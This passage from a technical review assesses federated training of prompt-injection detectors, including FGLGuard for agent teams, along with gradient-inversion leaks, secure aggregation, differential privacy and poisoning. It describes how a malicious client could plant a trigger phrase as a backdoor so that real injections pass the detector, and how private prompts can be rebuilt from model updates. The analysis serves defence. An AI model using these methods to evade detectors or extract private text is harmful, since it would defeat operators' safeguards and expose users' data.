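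An invented example with a single weight makes the error visible. Two clients have equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is ½*w*², so its best value is 0. Client B's loss is (3/2)(*w* − 4)², so its best value is 4, and an error of a given size costs B three times as much as it costs A. The best value for the pooled data is 3, which is closer to B's because B's data determines the weight more firmly. With a step size of 0.1, federated averaging settles at the following values, however many rounds it runs:

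| Local steps per round | Final value of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.68 |
| 20 | 2.13 |
| Until each client has fully fitted its own data | 2.00 |

Fully fitted clients return 0 and 4 every time, and the server can only average them. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, derived the largest error this can cause for losses of this shape. For fully fitted clients it is

ζ(*L* − *m*) / (2*mL*),

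where *m* and *L* are the smallest and largest curvatures of the clients' losses (1 and 3 here), and ζ measures how strongly the clients disagree at the pooled optimum (3 here). The formula gives 1, which is exactly the error in the last row. Wang also proved that, for a broad class of local updates, some error of this kind is the unavoidable price of faster convergence.

One remedy is to keep clients from moving too far. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, add a penalty to each client's loss:

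local loss + (μ/2) ‖*w*ₖ − *w*‖²

This term, called the proximal term, grows with the squared distance between the client's model and the one the server sent, and μ sets its strength. In the example, fully fitted clients would settle at 2.4 instead of 2 with μ = 1, and at 2.87 with μ = 10, although each round would then make less progress. Karimireddy and colleagues instead estimate each client's drift and subtract it during local training, which in theory removes the error.

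Federated learning works worst in practice when clients have only one kind of label. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, divided image and speech datasets among ten clients. Federated averaging did about as well as pooled training when every client had a random mix of classes, but when each client had a single class, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on handwritten digits, 51 on photographs and 55 on spoken keywords. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) also found that single-class clients were the hardest case, while differences in the style or amount of clients' data had little effect on federated averaging. Neither study used prompts, but a detector has only two classes, attacks and harmless text, so an operator who has never recorded an attack is a single-class client.

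### Jayathilaka's experiment

Jayathilaka applied federated averaging to prompt injection in November 2025. The dataset had 509 prompts, which Jayathilaka labelled as harmless or malicious partly by hand and partly with simple rules. An existing embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turned each prompt into 384 numbers, and a logistic regression used those numbers to classify the prompt. Each client therefore had to send only 385 numbers per round, one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a constant.

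Jayathilaka used 407 prompts for training and 102 for testing, and divided the training prompts among three simulated clients with different proportions of attacks. The article describes the second client in two incompatible ways:

| Client | Training prompts | Harmless share in the method | Harmless share in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 203 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 101 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 103 | 10% | 10% |

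The evaluation section calls the second client "approximately balanced" but gives its split as 10 to 90. That split is probably correct, because it would make half of the full training set harmless, as in the test set. It would also make the clients less alike, so the experiment would be a harder test of federated learning than the method section suggests.

The clients trained for ten rounds. Jayathilaka also trained the same kind of classifier on all 407 prompts at once. Both detectors classified all 102 test prompts correctly, with an AUC of 1. Jayathilaka concludes that federation can match centralised training even when clients' data differs, but acknowledges that the dataset is small and controlled and that real attacks would be harder to detect.

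### Why two perfect scores prove little

The test had 51 harmless prompts. If a detector's true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − *p*)⁵¹, which is still 5 percent when *p* is 5.7 percent. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a detector that flags 57 of every 1,000 harmless emails. The same arithmetic applies to the 51 attacks, so true recall could be as low as 94.3 percent.

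A test also can't reveal a cost of federation if both detectors get everything right. The prompts may have been easy to tell apart. Jayathilaka counts toxic content as malicious, as well as unauthorised instructions, and a classifier can recognise toxic language without learning anything about injection. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, which Fomin found makes detectors look much better than they do on unfamiliar data. It would have been useful to test each client's detector on its own too. If one of those had also scored 100 percent, the clients would have gained nothing measurable by cooperating.

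The ten rounds may also have achieved no more than a single round would have. Jayathilaka's clients fitted their logistic regressions by maximum likelihood using the software library scikit-learn, which by default adds a penalty for large weights, according to its *LogisticRegression* documentation. Each client had fewer prompts than the embedding has numbers, and a linear classifier can almost always separate so few points perfectly. Without a penalty, training would then keep increasing the weights forever. With the penalty, each client has a single best model, and training reaches it from any starting point.

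If each client trained until it reached that model, the server's average had no effect on the next round. Each client would have returned the same model in all ten rounds, so one round would have given the same result as ten. McMahan and colleagues noted that this can happen in problems with a single optimum, where enough local training makes the starting point irrelevant and further rounds bring no improvement.

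The outcome depends on settings that Jayathilaka does not report. A tutorial from Flower (2021), the federated learning library used in the experiment, limits each client to one training iteration per round and sets scikit-learn to continue from the server's model, so the rounds would matter. By default, scikit-learn discards the previous solution at each fit and runs for up to 100 iterations, which is probably enough to converge on such a small problem. Jayathilaka writes that clients started from the shared model, but this makes no difference if they then trained to convergence.

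In Wang's analysis, federated averaging also has its largest error when clients fully fit their local data. A perfect score under those conditions would be further evidence that the dataset is easy, since averaging three separately trained classifiers once would have been enough to achieve it.

Jayathilaka says the server takes an element-wise average of the clients' updates, but doesn't mention weighting clients by size. In a plain average, the client with mostly harmless prompts would have only a third of the influence despite holding half the prompts. If the 10-to-90 reading is right, the other two clients would then bias the detector towards flagging text. Testing on a larger and harder set of harmless prompts might have revealed this bias. Jayathilaka also leaves testing against attacks adapted to the detector for future work.

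### FGLGuard and teams of agents

Yu and colleagues published a larger study in September 2026. Their system, FGLGuard, detects unsafe behaviour in teams of LLM agents that message each other. One agent might read a web page that contains an injection and pass on its instruction in ordinary language, and another agent might then carry it out. A detector that checks only that agent's text could miss the attack.

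FGLGuard therefore represents a team's work as a graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow from each sender to each recipient. The same MiniLM model that Jayathilaka used embeds everything the agents write. A node's initial features are the average of that agent's embeddings over the last three rounds of conversation, and each arrow carries the receiving agent's embeddings from those rounds. The detector then updates each node using the agents that send messages to it:

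*h*ⱼ′ = σ(Σᵢ αᵢⱼ *W* *h*ᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of features for sender *i*, *W* is a learned matrix, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The attention weights αᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 for each recipient, determine how much each sender counts. After two of these updates, an agent's features can reflect what happened two messages upstream, and a final logistic layer converts them into a risk score. FGLGuard then uses the highest score among the acting agent and the agents that send to it directly, so harmless-looking text from the acting agent can't mask a high score for a compromised sender.

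The clients train this detector using a proximal term (μ = 0.01) for 40 rounds, making two passes over their own data in each. A separate model labels most of the training episodes as safe or unsafe, and every agent in an episode gets the same label. The clients then send the server the scores and labels for a set of validation episodes, but not their text. The server chooses the threshold that gives the highest recall while keeping the false-positive rate within a budget, usually 10 percent.

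Yu and colleagues changed how federated averaging weights operators in different lines of work. Their formula gives each domain an equal share of the total weight, then divides that share among the domain's clients by size. If customer-service operators had 9,000 agent nodes and coding operators had 1,000, ordinary federated averaging would give the coding operators 10 percent of the weight, while this formula would give them half. An operator in a large domain may lose accuracy as a result. In one experiment, domain balancing raised AUC from 0.713 to 0.797 and from 0.519 to 0.589 on two smaller datasets, but lowered it from 0.704 to 0.673 on the largest.

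But those gains are hard to explain. Yu and colleagues say they gave each domain 1,000 training nodes in that experiment and measure a client's size in nodes. Weighting by size should then have given the domains equal influence, so the two averages should have been nearly identical.

### Federated, pooled and local training

The main comparison uses three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour, R-Judge consists of agent records with human labels, and AgentDojo tests prompt injection specifically. Yu and colleagues divided each benchmark's training episodes among four clients. The table gives the AUC for two federated detectors and a pooled one, and the average AUC for detectors that clients trained alone.

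| Benchmark | Test episodes | FGLGuard | Federated averaging | Pooled | Local only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 400 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.666 |
| R-Judge | 113 | 0.895 | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| AgentDojo | 47 | 0.680 | 0.653 | 0.676 | 0.584 |

FGLGuard beats the pooled detector on all three, which is surprising because the pooled detector learned from the same episodes without the complications of averaging. Yu and colleagues call the pooled result a ceiling that federation "clears". But the two detectors use different features. The pooled one is G-Safeguard, an earlier system with the same type of attention layer. It builds an agent's features from incoming messages, so it has almost no information about an agent that receives none. FGLGuard uses the agent's own words instead. Part of its lead may therefore come from better features, which a pooled detector could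 use too.

Federated averaging can occasionally outperform conventional training legitimately. McMahan and colleagues saw slightly higher accuracy with it and suspected that averaging reduces overfitting. To show whether that happened here, Yu and colleagues would have to report results for FGLGuard's own model trained on the pooled episodes of each benchmark. The difference between the two federated columns is also puzzling, because it comes entirely from the proximal term, which is meant to help when clients differ, and here the clients received random shares of the same data.

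A second experiment is closer to a fair comparison. Yu and colleagues gave four pairs of clients data from different domains, then pooled the same episodes and trained on them for an equivalent amount of time.

| Domain | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Injections in tool results | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.662 |
| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.619 |

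These scores are close, although the first row has the same problem as Jayathilaka's test, since both detectors are nearly perfect. The largest gap favours pooling and is on AgentDojo, the harder of the two prompt injection tests. Its test set has about 18 attacks and 29 harmless episodes, so the sampling error of a single AUC is around 0.08. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, but this does not reduce the sampling error because the test episodes stay the same. The gap of 0.03 could therefore be due to chance, and the true gap could also be larger.

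The evidence that federation beats training alone is stronger. Local detectors did worse on every benchmark, by 0.06 to 0.13. Borrowing another operator's detector didn't work well either, because detectors trained on the other domains had average AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57. An operator with little data of its own therefore had a reason to join the federation.

Yu and colleagues also ran FGLGuard live on AgentDojo. Without a detector, 40.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. FGLGuard reduced this to 23.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 28 percent. The pooled detector reduced it to 26.2 percent, which is inside that interval, and the four local detectors reduced it to 31.7 percent on average. The agents completed 65.0 percent of their ordinary tasks with FGLGuard and 57.5 percent without a detector. This gain is probably noise from a small test, since blocking or revising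 answers would not obviously make agents more capable. The attacks all used one standard template, and none adapted to the detector.

### When only some clients have attacks

Yu and colleagues then made the clients' data less alike. In the most extreme version, each client had only safe or only unsafe episodes, so half of them had no attacks to learn from. The pooled detector's AUC stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 because the pool still contained the same episodes. FGLGuard's AUC fell to 0.578 and ordinary federated averaging's to 0.522. Local training scored 0.509, which is practically chance.

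The proximal term closed only about a third of the gap between federated averaging and pooled training. The drift correction of Karimireddy and colleagues has better theoretical guarantees, but it fell to 0.540 at a much milder level of skew.

Most operators of LLM applications would be close to this extreme, with a great deal of harmless text and almost no labelled attacks. In another test, Yu and colleagues made only 5 percent of episodes unsafe and gave most clients predominantly one label. FGLGuard caught 22 percent of unsafe episodes at a false-positive rate of up to 10 percent. Counting each unsafe episode more heavily in training, a common response to rare labels, reduced that share to 1 percent.

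Operators could give every client some attacks to train on. Zhao and colleagues gave all their clients a shared dataset, 5 percent the size of the training data, and raised accuracy on photographs by about 30 percentage points. For prompt injection, the shared data could come from the public contests. But if all the attacks came from a contest and all the harmless text from operators' inboxes, the detector could learn to recognise contest text instead of attacks. Fomin's experiments suggest this is a serious risk. Each client would therefore also need harmless text from the same public sources. Neither Jayathilaka nor Yu and colleagues tested such a mixture.

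### How close federation comes to pooling

Larger tests in other fields do find lower accuracy with federated training. *FedXCrop* (2026) trained a model to recognise crop diseases from photographs. When all clients had the same mix of diseases, federated accuracy was 98.81 percent and pooled accuracy was 99.38 percent. In one pair of runs, only the pooled model was right on 32 images and only the federated model was right on 8, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In a test of 102 prompts, the same gap in accuracy would be about half a prompt. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) compared the two approaches on tables of medical, financial and other data, with clients whose data differed moderately. Federated accuracy was about 2 to 10 percentage points lower than pooled accuracy on four of the datasets, and about 1 point lower on a fifth.

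Small losses matter more for a detector than for a crop classifier, because where attacks are rare, even a slightly higher false-positive rate can add more false alarms than there are attacks. Neither study of agents or prompts measured recall at the false-positive rates of 0.1 percent or less that applications with rare attacks need. On two of the three main benchmarks, FGLGuard and the pooled detector it was compared with both have AUCs around 0.7, which leaves them far from usable at those rates, so their similar performance is of little use to an operator.

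Both studies also simulated the federation. Yu and colleagues trained all their clients on one computer from public benchmarks, and acknowledge this as a limitation. Their Agent-SafetyBench clients shared the same agents and labelling model, whereas separate companies would use different agents and might disagree about what counts as an attack. When Yu and colleagues replaced the agents' underlying model, FGLGuard's AUC on that benchmark fell from 0.726 to 0.637, even after retraining. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-5's labels for samples from FGLGuard's runs agreed only moderately with the labelling model's (Cohen's kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

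Federated learning is already used in other fields. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes hospitals that train models together without pooling patient data, and mature systems in finance and manufacturing. It notes that the pace of some commercial projects depends more on negotiating contracts than on computing power. For prompt injection, the two studies support a narrower claim than the one they make. Federation can come close to pooling when every client has a fair supply of labelled attacks, and it can beat each client training alone. When the attacks are concentrated in a few clients, pooling works clearly better, at least until someone shows that public attack data can fill the gap.

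## What federated training leaks, and how it can be poisoned

In federated learning, operators keep their prompts and send out model updates, but someone who receives an update can sometimes recover prompts from it. The two standard protections are secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, and differential privacy, which limits each prompt's influence and adds noise. Both make it harder to stop a malicious client from sabotaging the detector.

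### From one update to an embedding

The leak is easiest to follow in logistic regression. Let *p* be the detector's score for a text with the embedding *x*, and let *y* be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. When the total behind the score, *w* · *x* + *b*, rises, the training penalty changes at a rate of *p* − *y*. The total itself changes at a rate of *x* with the weights and 1 with the constant. Multiplying these rates gives the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model:

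gradient for the weights = (*p* − *y*) *x*

gradient for the constant = *p* − *y*

Dividing the weight gradient by *p* − *y* returns *x*. Suppose a client trains only on the email from the earlier example, which has *x* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) and a score of 0.668, and labels it an attack. Then *p* − *y* = −0.332, and the weight gradient is (−0.2656, −0.0332, −0.1328). Dividing each number by −0.332 gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), the exact embedding. The minus sign also reveals the label, because *p* − *y* is negative only for an attack.

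In federated averaging, clients send a new model instead of a gradient, but whoever runs the server has the old model and can subtract it. The step size multiplies both parts of the gradient, so it cancels when one part is divided by the other. An attacker could then reconstruct text from the embedding with a method such as Vec2Text.

### Larger batches and more steps

With a batch of prompts, the same division gives a mixture of their embeddings:

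Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ / Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

If the client also trains on a harmless email with the embedding (0.2, 0.6, 0.5), which the same detector scores at 0.279, the division gives about (4.0, −2.5, −0.1). This resembles neither email. An update to Jayathilaka's detector has 385 numbers, while the embeddings of 100 prompts have 38,400, so division cannot separate the prompts. Jayathilaka's smallest client had 101 prompts, so it was much less exposed than a client with one, even though the experiment used neither standard protection.

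A large batch doesn't guarantee that a prompt stays private. If a client fully fits its data, then adds one prompt and fits again, the difference between the two models comes from that prompt. Taking more local steps doesn't necessarily help either. If a client trains on one prompt without a penalty for large weights, each step changes the weights by some number times the same *x* and changes the constant by that number, so dividing the total change in the weights by the total change in the constant still returns *x*.

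### Recovering text from a language model's updates

Fine-tuning a language model produces far larger updates, which give an attacker more to work with. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) gives the general method. If *B*\* is the private batch and ∇*L*(*B*\*) its gradient, the attacker looks for the batch *B* that minimises

*D*(∇*L*(*B*), ∇*L*(*B*\*)),

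where *D* measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker starts with a random guess, computes its gradient and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match.

Newer attacks narrow the search for private tokens. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The gradients of some layers contain only combinations of the private tokens' lists, so an attacker can check whether a candidate token's list fits those combinations. The check stops working when the batch has about as many tokens as the hidden dimension, because every candidate then fits.

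*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a fine-tuned detector. Its attack targeted a 300-million-parameter encoder as it trained to sort encyclopedia text into two classes. From the gradient of one 16-token passage, the attack recovered text with a ROUGE-1 score of 90.8, where 100 means that all the tokens match. With sixteen such passages in the batch, the score was 60.3. Longer passages were harder to put in order. For one 256-token passage, ROUGE-1 was 64.5, but ROUGE-L, which also accounts for word order, was only 26.5.

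Larger batches and long local training do not reliably prevent recovery. Li and Li (2026) report in *SOMP* that their attack on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached a ROUGE-L of 76.4 on batches of 16 film reviews, compared with 31.6 for an earlier attack. On the smaller GPT-2, they recovered short reviews with a ROUGE-1 of 95.7 even when a client had gone through its data 20 times before sending the update.

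*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) showed that another client can carry out the attack too. Every client receives the shared model before and after a round, so it can compute the average gradient from the difference and subtract its own contribution to get the average of the others'. The paper's program then proposes sentences and checks whether each one's gradient is present in that average. It subtracts the gradients of confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and repeats the search.

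In one test, four other clients each trained on 32 short film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 reviews word for word, and repeated subtraction raised this to 100. Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2 percent of sentences exactly from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Earlier attacks recovered none on such averages. When texts are longer, the program can confirm wrong sentences. For Enron emails cut off at 96 tokens, only two-thirds of the sentences it confirmed were correct.

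The full attack works only on certain model designs, and it relies on the model learning to predict every next token, whereas most detectors learn to predict a single label. But its first step, identifying which tokens appear in the client's text, should work on many fine-tuned detectors. Models use a table to convert tokens into numbers, and in some models training changes only the rows for tokens in the client's text. Shrikanth and colleagues used this to identify 866 of the 921 tokens in one test, with no false positives. An update could therefore reveal that a client's emails contain the word "oncologist" even if nobody can reconstruct a sentence. Developers can prevent this leak by keeping the table fixed during training.

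Updates also reveal facts about a client as a whole. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) simulated ten oilfield sites jointly training a network intrusion detector in *PVBRF-ID*. Using only the updates, they estimated how common each type of traffic was at each site, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true values. A company might not want its competitors to know which attacks it is facing.

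### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without receiving any of them in readable form. In one version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

For example, the three companies in the earlier federated averaging example contribute 0.30, 0.06 and −0.04 to the shared weight, after adjusting for size. Suppose the first and second agree on 7, the first and third on 3, and the second and third on 5. They send

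0.30 + 7 + 3 = 10.30

0.06 − 7 + 5 = −1.94

−0.04 − 3 − 5 = −8.04

The total is still 0.32. Real protocols draw the random numbers from a range large enough that a masked value reveals nothing. They also need a way to recover when a client disconnects, because its random numbers would otherwise stay in the total.

*Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (Soudan, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the server can decrypt updates only after hundreds or thousands of clients have taken part. The protocol suits phones better than a federation of four companies. With two clients, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues uses only the average, so secure aggregation would not stop it.

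### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the result itself can reveal. The standard training method, DP-SGD, first clips each example's gradient *g*ᵢ so that its length is at most *C*. It then adds random noise to the sum:

*g̃* = (1/*B*) [ Σᵢ *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C* / ‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise ]

*B* is the number of examples in the batch, and the noise for each number in the gradient has a standard deviation of σ*C*.

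Clipping limits each example's influence so that a known amount of noise can hide it. Without the noise, it does not protect the email in the example, because it multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, and dividing the weight part by the constant part still returns *x*. Clipping also did not reduce recovery in Shrikanth and colleagues' tests.

The privacy budget, ε, measures how well the noise hides any one example. For any example and any set of possible results,

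P(result with the example) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With a budget of 1, including an email can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If an observer thought there was a 50 percent chance that the email was in the training data, the result could raise that to at most about 73 percent. A budget of 3 would allow 95 percent. Every round of training uses up some of the budget.

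The budget also depends on what counts as one example. If one example is a single prompt, a user who contributed 200 prompts gets much weaker protection. If it is a client's whole dataset, protection is stronger but needs much more noise.

Choosing a noise level because it defeated one attack is risky. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered nothing at any noise level they tested. But Kalikman and colleagues recovered a 16-token passage from a 4-billion-parameter model with a ROUGE-1 of 71, despite noise that barely affected the model's accuracy on a quiz. Their attack on the encoder was more sensitive to noise, and its ROUGE-1 fell from 90.8 to 48.1 under one-hundredth of that amount. These tests added noise without the clipping and accounting needed for a privacy budget, whose guarantee holds even against future attacks.

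### Poisoning

An attacker who controls a client can poison the shared detector by mislabelling data or altering the update the client sends. Suppose the attacker takes emails that ask an assistant to forward invoices, adds the phrase "under the revised vendor policy", and labels them harmless. If the detector learns to associate the phrase with harmless emails, the attacker can use it to get real injections past the detector. This backdoor is hard to notice because the detector still works on inputs without the phrase.

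Aljumaily and colleagues tested poisoning by giving an attacker control of two of their ten sites. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for 15 classes of traffic. When the two sites reversed and enlarged their updates, macro-F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.091, which an operator would notice immediately. A backdoor lowered it only to 0.693, yet every attack that contained the trigger passed as normal traffic.

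An attacker can also gain weight in the average by exaggerating the size of its dataset. The domain balancing that Yu and colleagues propose could help an attacker too, because the only client in a domain gets that domain's entire share.

Poison can also enter through honest clients. *ProtegoFed* (2026) examines poisoned examples scattered across the data of all clients, and reports that existing defences fail against them. For an email detector, an attacker might send messages containing the trigger phrase to many companies and hope staff label them harmless.

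Jayathilaka leaves poisoning to future work. The same gap exists in network security, where federated detectors have a longer history. *BRFID* (2026) cites a review which found that research on these detectors mostly assumes honest participants.

### Robust averaging and unusual clients

Robust averaging limits the influence of updates that differ sharply from the rest. One method takes the median of the clients' values for each weight instead of the mean. If nine clients send a change of 0.1 and an attacker sends −5, the mean is −0.41 but the median is still 0.1. Another method, multi-Krum, keeps only the updates closest to their neighbours.

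These methods need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The filter in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also needs individual updates, which it uses to try to identify malicious clients when they make up 20 to 50 percent of the federation.

Robust averaging can also remove information from honest participants. Suppose one company is the first of ten to encounter a new kind of injection, and its update raises a weight by 2 while the other nine leave it unchanged. The median change is 0, so the new attack doesn't change that weight in the shared detector. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, none of the sites was malicious, but multi-Krum accepted 93.5 percent of updates from the sites with the most typical traffic and only 40.7 percent from those with the least typical.

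Differential privacy further complicates robust averaging. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that clipping and noise change the statistics used to separate honest updates from malicious ones. Discarding updates also changes the influence of each remaining update, which affects the privacy calculation.

### The effect on rare attacks

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined DP-SGD with median aggregation in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*. Ten simulated clients trained a detector on network traffic records. Without privacy noise, the detector had an F1 of 0.954, and its detection rate for the attack category it caught least often was 75 percent of the rate for the one it caught most often. With a privacy budget of 1, F1 fell to 0.738 and that ratio fell to 20.5 percent.

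Detection suffered most in the rarest categories. The detector caught 52.5 percent of the 80 Shellcode attacks and only one of the five Worms attacks. Five examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but differential privacy naturally causes some loss on rare attacks because it limits how much the model can learn from a pattern that appears in only a few examples.

These figures come from a tuned detector. Tory and colleagues first trained with the same step size at every privacy budget, and F1 at a budget of 1 was only 0.007. Poor settings can therefore make differential privacy look much worse than it is. At a budget of 3, the detector caught at least four of the five Worms attacks in every test.

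Tory and colleagues suggest that noise makes updates about rare attacks look like malicious ones, so the median suppresses them. But they used the median in every run of the main experiment, so they can't separate its effect from that of the noise. The ratio between categories is also hard to interpret. At a budget of 1, it doubled when 40 percent of clients flipped their labels, although poisoning should not make a detector better. The experiment shows that combining noise with the median can work badly for rare attacks, but it is weak evidence that the median is the cause.

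### A two-server compromise

Aljumaily and colleagues designed a system that checks updates without exposing them. Each client splits its update *u* into a random part *s* and the remainder, *u* − *s*, and sends one part to each of two servers. Neither part alone reveals anything about the update. The servers use cryptography to jointly check that the update is not too large and does not point too far away from a reference update, which they compute from a small set of clean data. For each client, the check reveals only whether the update passed, and the servers add up the updates that did.

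The table compares their design with three other methods. The adaptive attacker controls three of the ten sites and knows the rules of the check.

| Method | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, reversed updates | Macro-F1, adaptive attacker | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 40% |
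| Two servers, with clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.641 | 99% |

Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and, like multi-Krum, needs readable updates. The two-server design is nearly as robust as multi-Krum against attempts to ruin the detector, and it is fairer to unusual sites. Without clipping, it accepted more than 99 percent of updates from both the most and the least typical sites, but with a stricter limit on update size it accepted only 34 percent from the least typical. The clean data probably included every type of attack, so the experiment doesn't show how the check would treat an attack missing from that data.

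The design fails against backdoors, whose updates are small and point in an ordinary direction. Adding noise and a further limit on the average reduced backdoor success to 15 percent, but the privacy budget was 41, far too large to guarantee anything. For *T* rounds and a noise multiplier *z*, their formula simplifies to

ε = *T* / (2*z*²) + √(2*T* ln(1/δ)) / *z*.

With 30 rounds and a δ of 0.00001, a budget of 1 would require about 27 times as much noise, and just doubling the noise lowered macro-F1 to 0.615. This budget covers a client's whole dataset, so it isn't comparable with budgets for single records. Protecting a whole client reduces performance especially sharply in a federation of only ten.

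The design needs about 19 times as much communication as ordinary federated averaging. In each round, every client uploads 32 bytes per parameter, which is about 12 kilobytes for a detector like Jayathilaka's and nearly 6 gigabytes for one the size of Protect AI's. The proof that the arithmetic is correct covers only models with fewer than about 524,000 parameters. Two organisations must run the servers without colluding. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated some of the cryptography instead of building it.

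### From network traffic to prompts

The experiments on robust averaging and rare attacks all used network traffic. No published study appears to have tested differential privacy or robust averaging on a federated prompt injection detector, so it is unknown how much either would reduce its recall.

There is reason to expect similar trouble here, because a new injection may first appear at only one operator. But public collections of attacks need no privacy protection, so a server could train on them without noise and use differential privacy only for the operators' private text. This would not help with a new attack that appears only in private prompts.

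A small classifier on a fixed embedding model would be the easiest detector to protect. Its updates contain few numbers, so the two-server design could handle them with little overhead. Developers would have to measure its recall separately for each kind of attack, because an average could hide a drop in recall on a rare kind.

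## Running the detector on the user's device

Federated learning keeps prompts local during training, but the finished detector still needs the full text of everything it scores. An operator can run it where the text already is, on the user's phone or laptop, or on a server the user's employer controls. These two options keep the text from different readers.

### Who can still read the prompt

A detector on a personal device can check an email for prompt injection without sending it to the employer or a security company. Running the detector on the employer's server also keeps the email from outside companies, but the employer's administrators may be able to read it. This matters when an employee asks an assistant about a letter from a clinic or a job offer from a competitor.

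The benefit also depends on where the application's main model runs. The table assumes that the application keeps no copies of its own.

| Where the detector runs | Where the main model runs | Who receives the prompt, besides the user |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | User's device | Nobody |
| User's device | Cloud | The cloud provider |
| Employer's server | Employer's server | The employer |
| Employer's server | Cloud | The employer and the cloud provider |
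| Security company's server | Cloud | The security company and the cloud provider |

In the second row, the local detector avoids exposing the prompt to a second company, but the company running the main model still sees it. This is the usual situation, because personal assistants such as OpenClaw send nearly every query to cloud models, as Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) report in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*. When they replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points on two benchmarks. They then had cloud models redesign the prompts, tools and settings around local models, which brought accuracy to within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average. Users may therefore be able to run the main model on their own hardware too, although the redesign gives a cloud model records of the assistant's work.

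Local detection keeps some text on the device even when the assistant uses a cloud model. The detector can scan every email on arrival, and the assistant then sends the cloud model only the emails it needs to answer a question. The cloud model never receives emails that the detector blocks.

### nokast-secureRAG

Rai designed nokast-secureRAG to run locally. This small detector judges a retrieved text together with the user's question. It consists of an open model with about 500 million parameters and 17.6 megabytes of extra weights from fine-tuning. Merged into one file, the model and extra weights take up about 1 gigabyte.

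In October 2026, Rai compared it with other detectors on 659 synthetic examples. All of them are small enough to run locally.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per text, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 37 ms |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 90.0% | 69.0% | 6 ms |
| Protect AI, second version | 88.8% | 7.0% | 13 ms |
| Pattern-matching rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | Under 1 ms |
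| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 43.7% | 45.9% | 88 ms |
| Rai's model before fine-tuning | 11.6% | 5.9% | 55 ms |

The comparison favours nokast-secureRAG because its training and test data came from the same source and shared attack templates, an advantage none of the other detectors had. Its false-positive rate is also too high for most inboxes. If one email in 1,000 were an attack, nokast-secureRAG would raise about 26 false alarms for each attack it caught.

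Rai also tested the detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark of false statements written to mislead question-answering systems. It flagged two of them (0.7 percent), while the same model before fine-tuning flagged 14.3 percent. These passages contain no instructions, so they aren't prompt injections, but an operator worried about planted misinformation would need a separate check.

A user waiting for an answer will notice how long the detector takes to check a single text more than its speed on batches. The median time for a single text was 404 milliseconds, or 293 with faster serving software, while Rai had aimed for under 100. Most of the delay comes from the detector writing a reason of about 36 words before it gives the label. Rai suggests training a version that outputs only the label, but has not tested one. These times come from a desktop machine with 121 gigabytes of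 memory, so a phone would probably be slower.

### CourtGuard

CourtGuard, the three-model debate that Wu and Maslowski published in October 2025, needs much more computing power. They tested it with Gemma 3 12B and two smaller open models, and compared each version with a single judge based on the same model. They measured recall on attacks from the email assistant contest and false positives on NotInject, the set of harmless prompts full of trigger words.

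| Model | Single judge: recall | Single judge: false positives | CourtGuard: recall | CourtGuard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 42% | 74% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 60% | 9% | 15% | 5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 1% | 26% | 1% |

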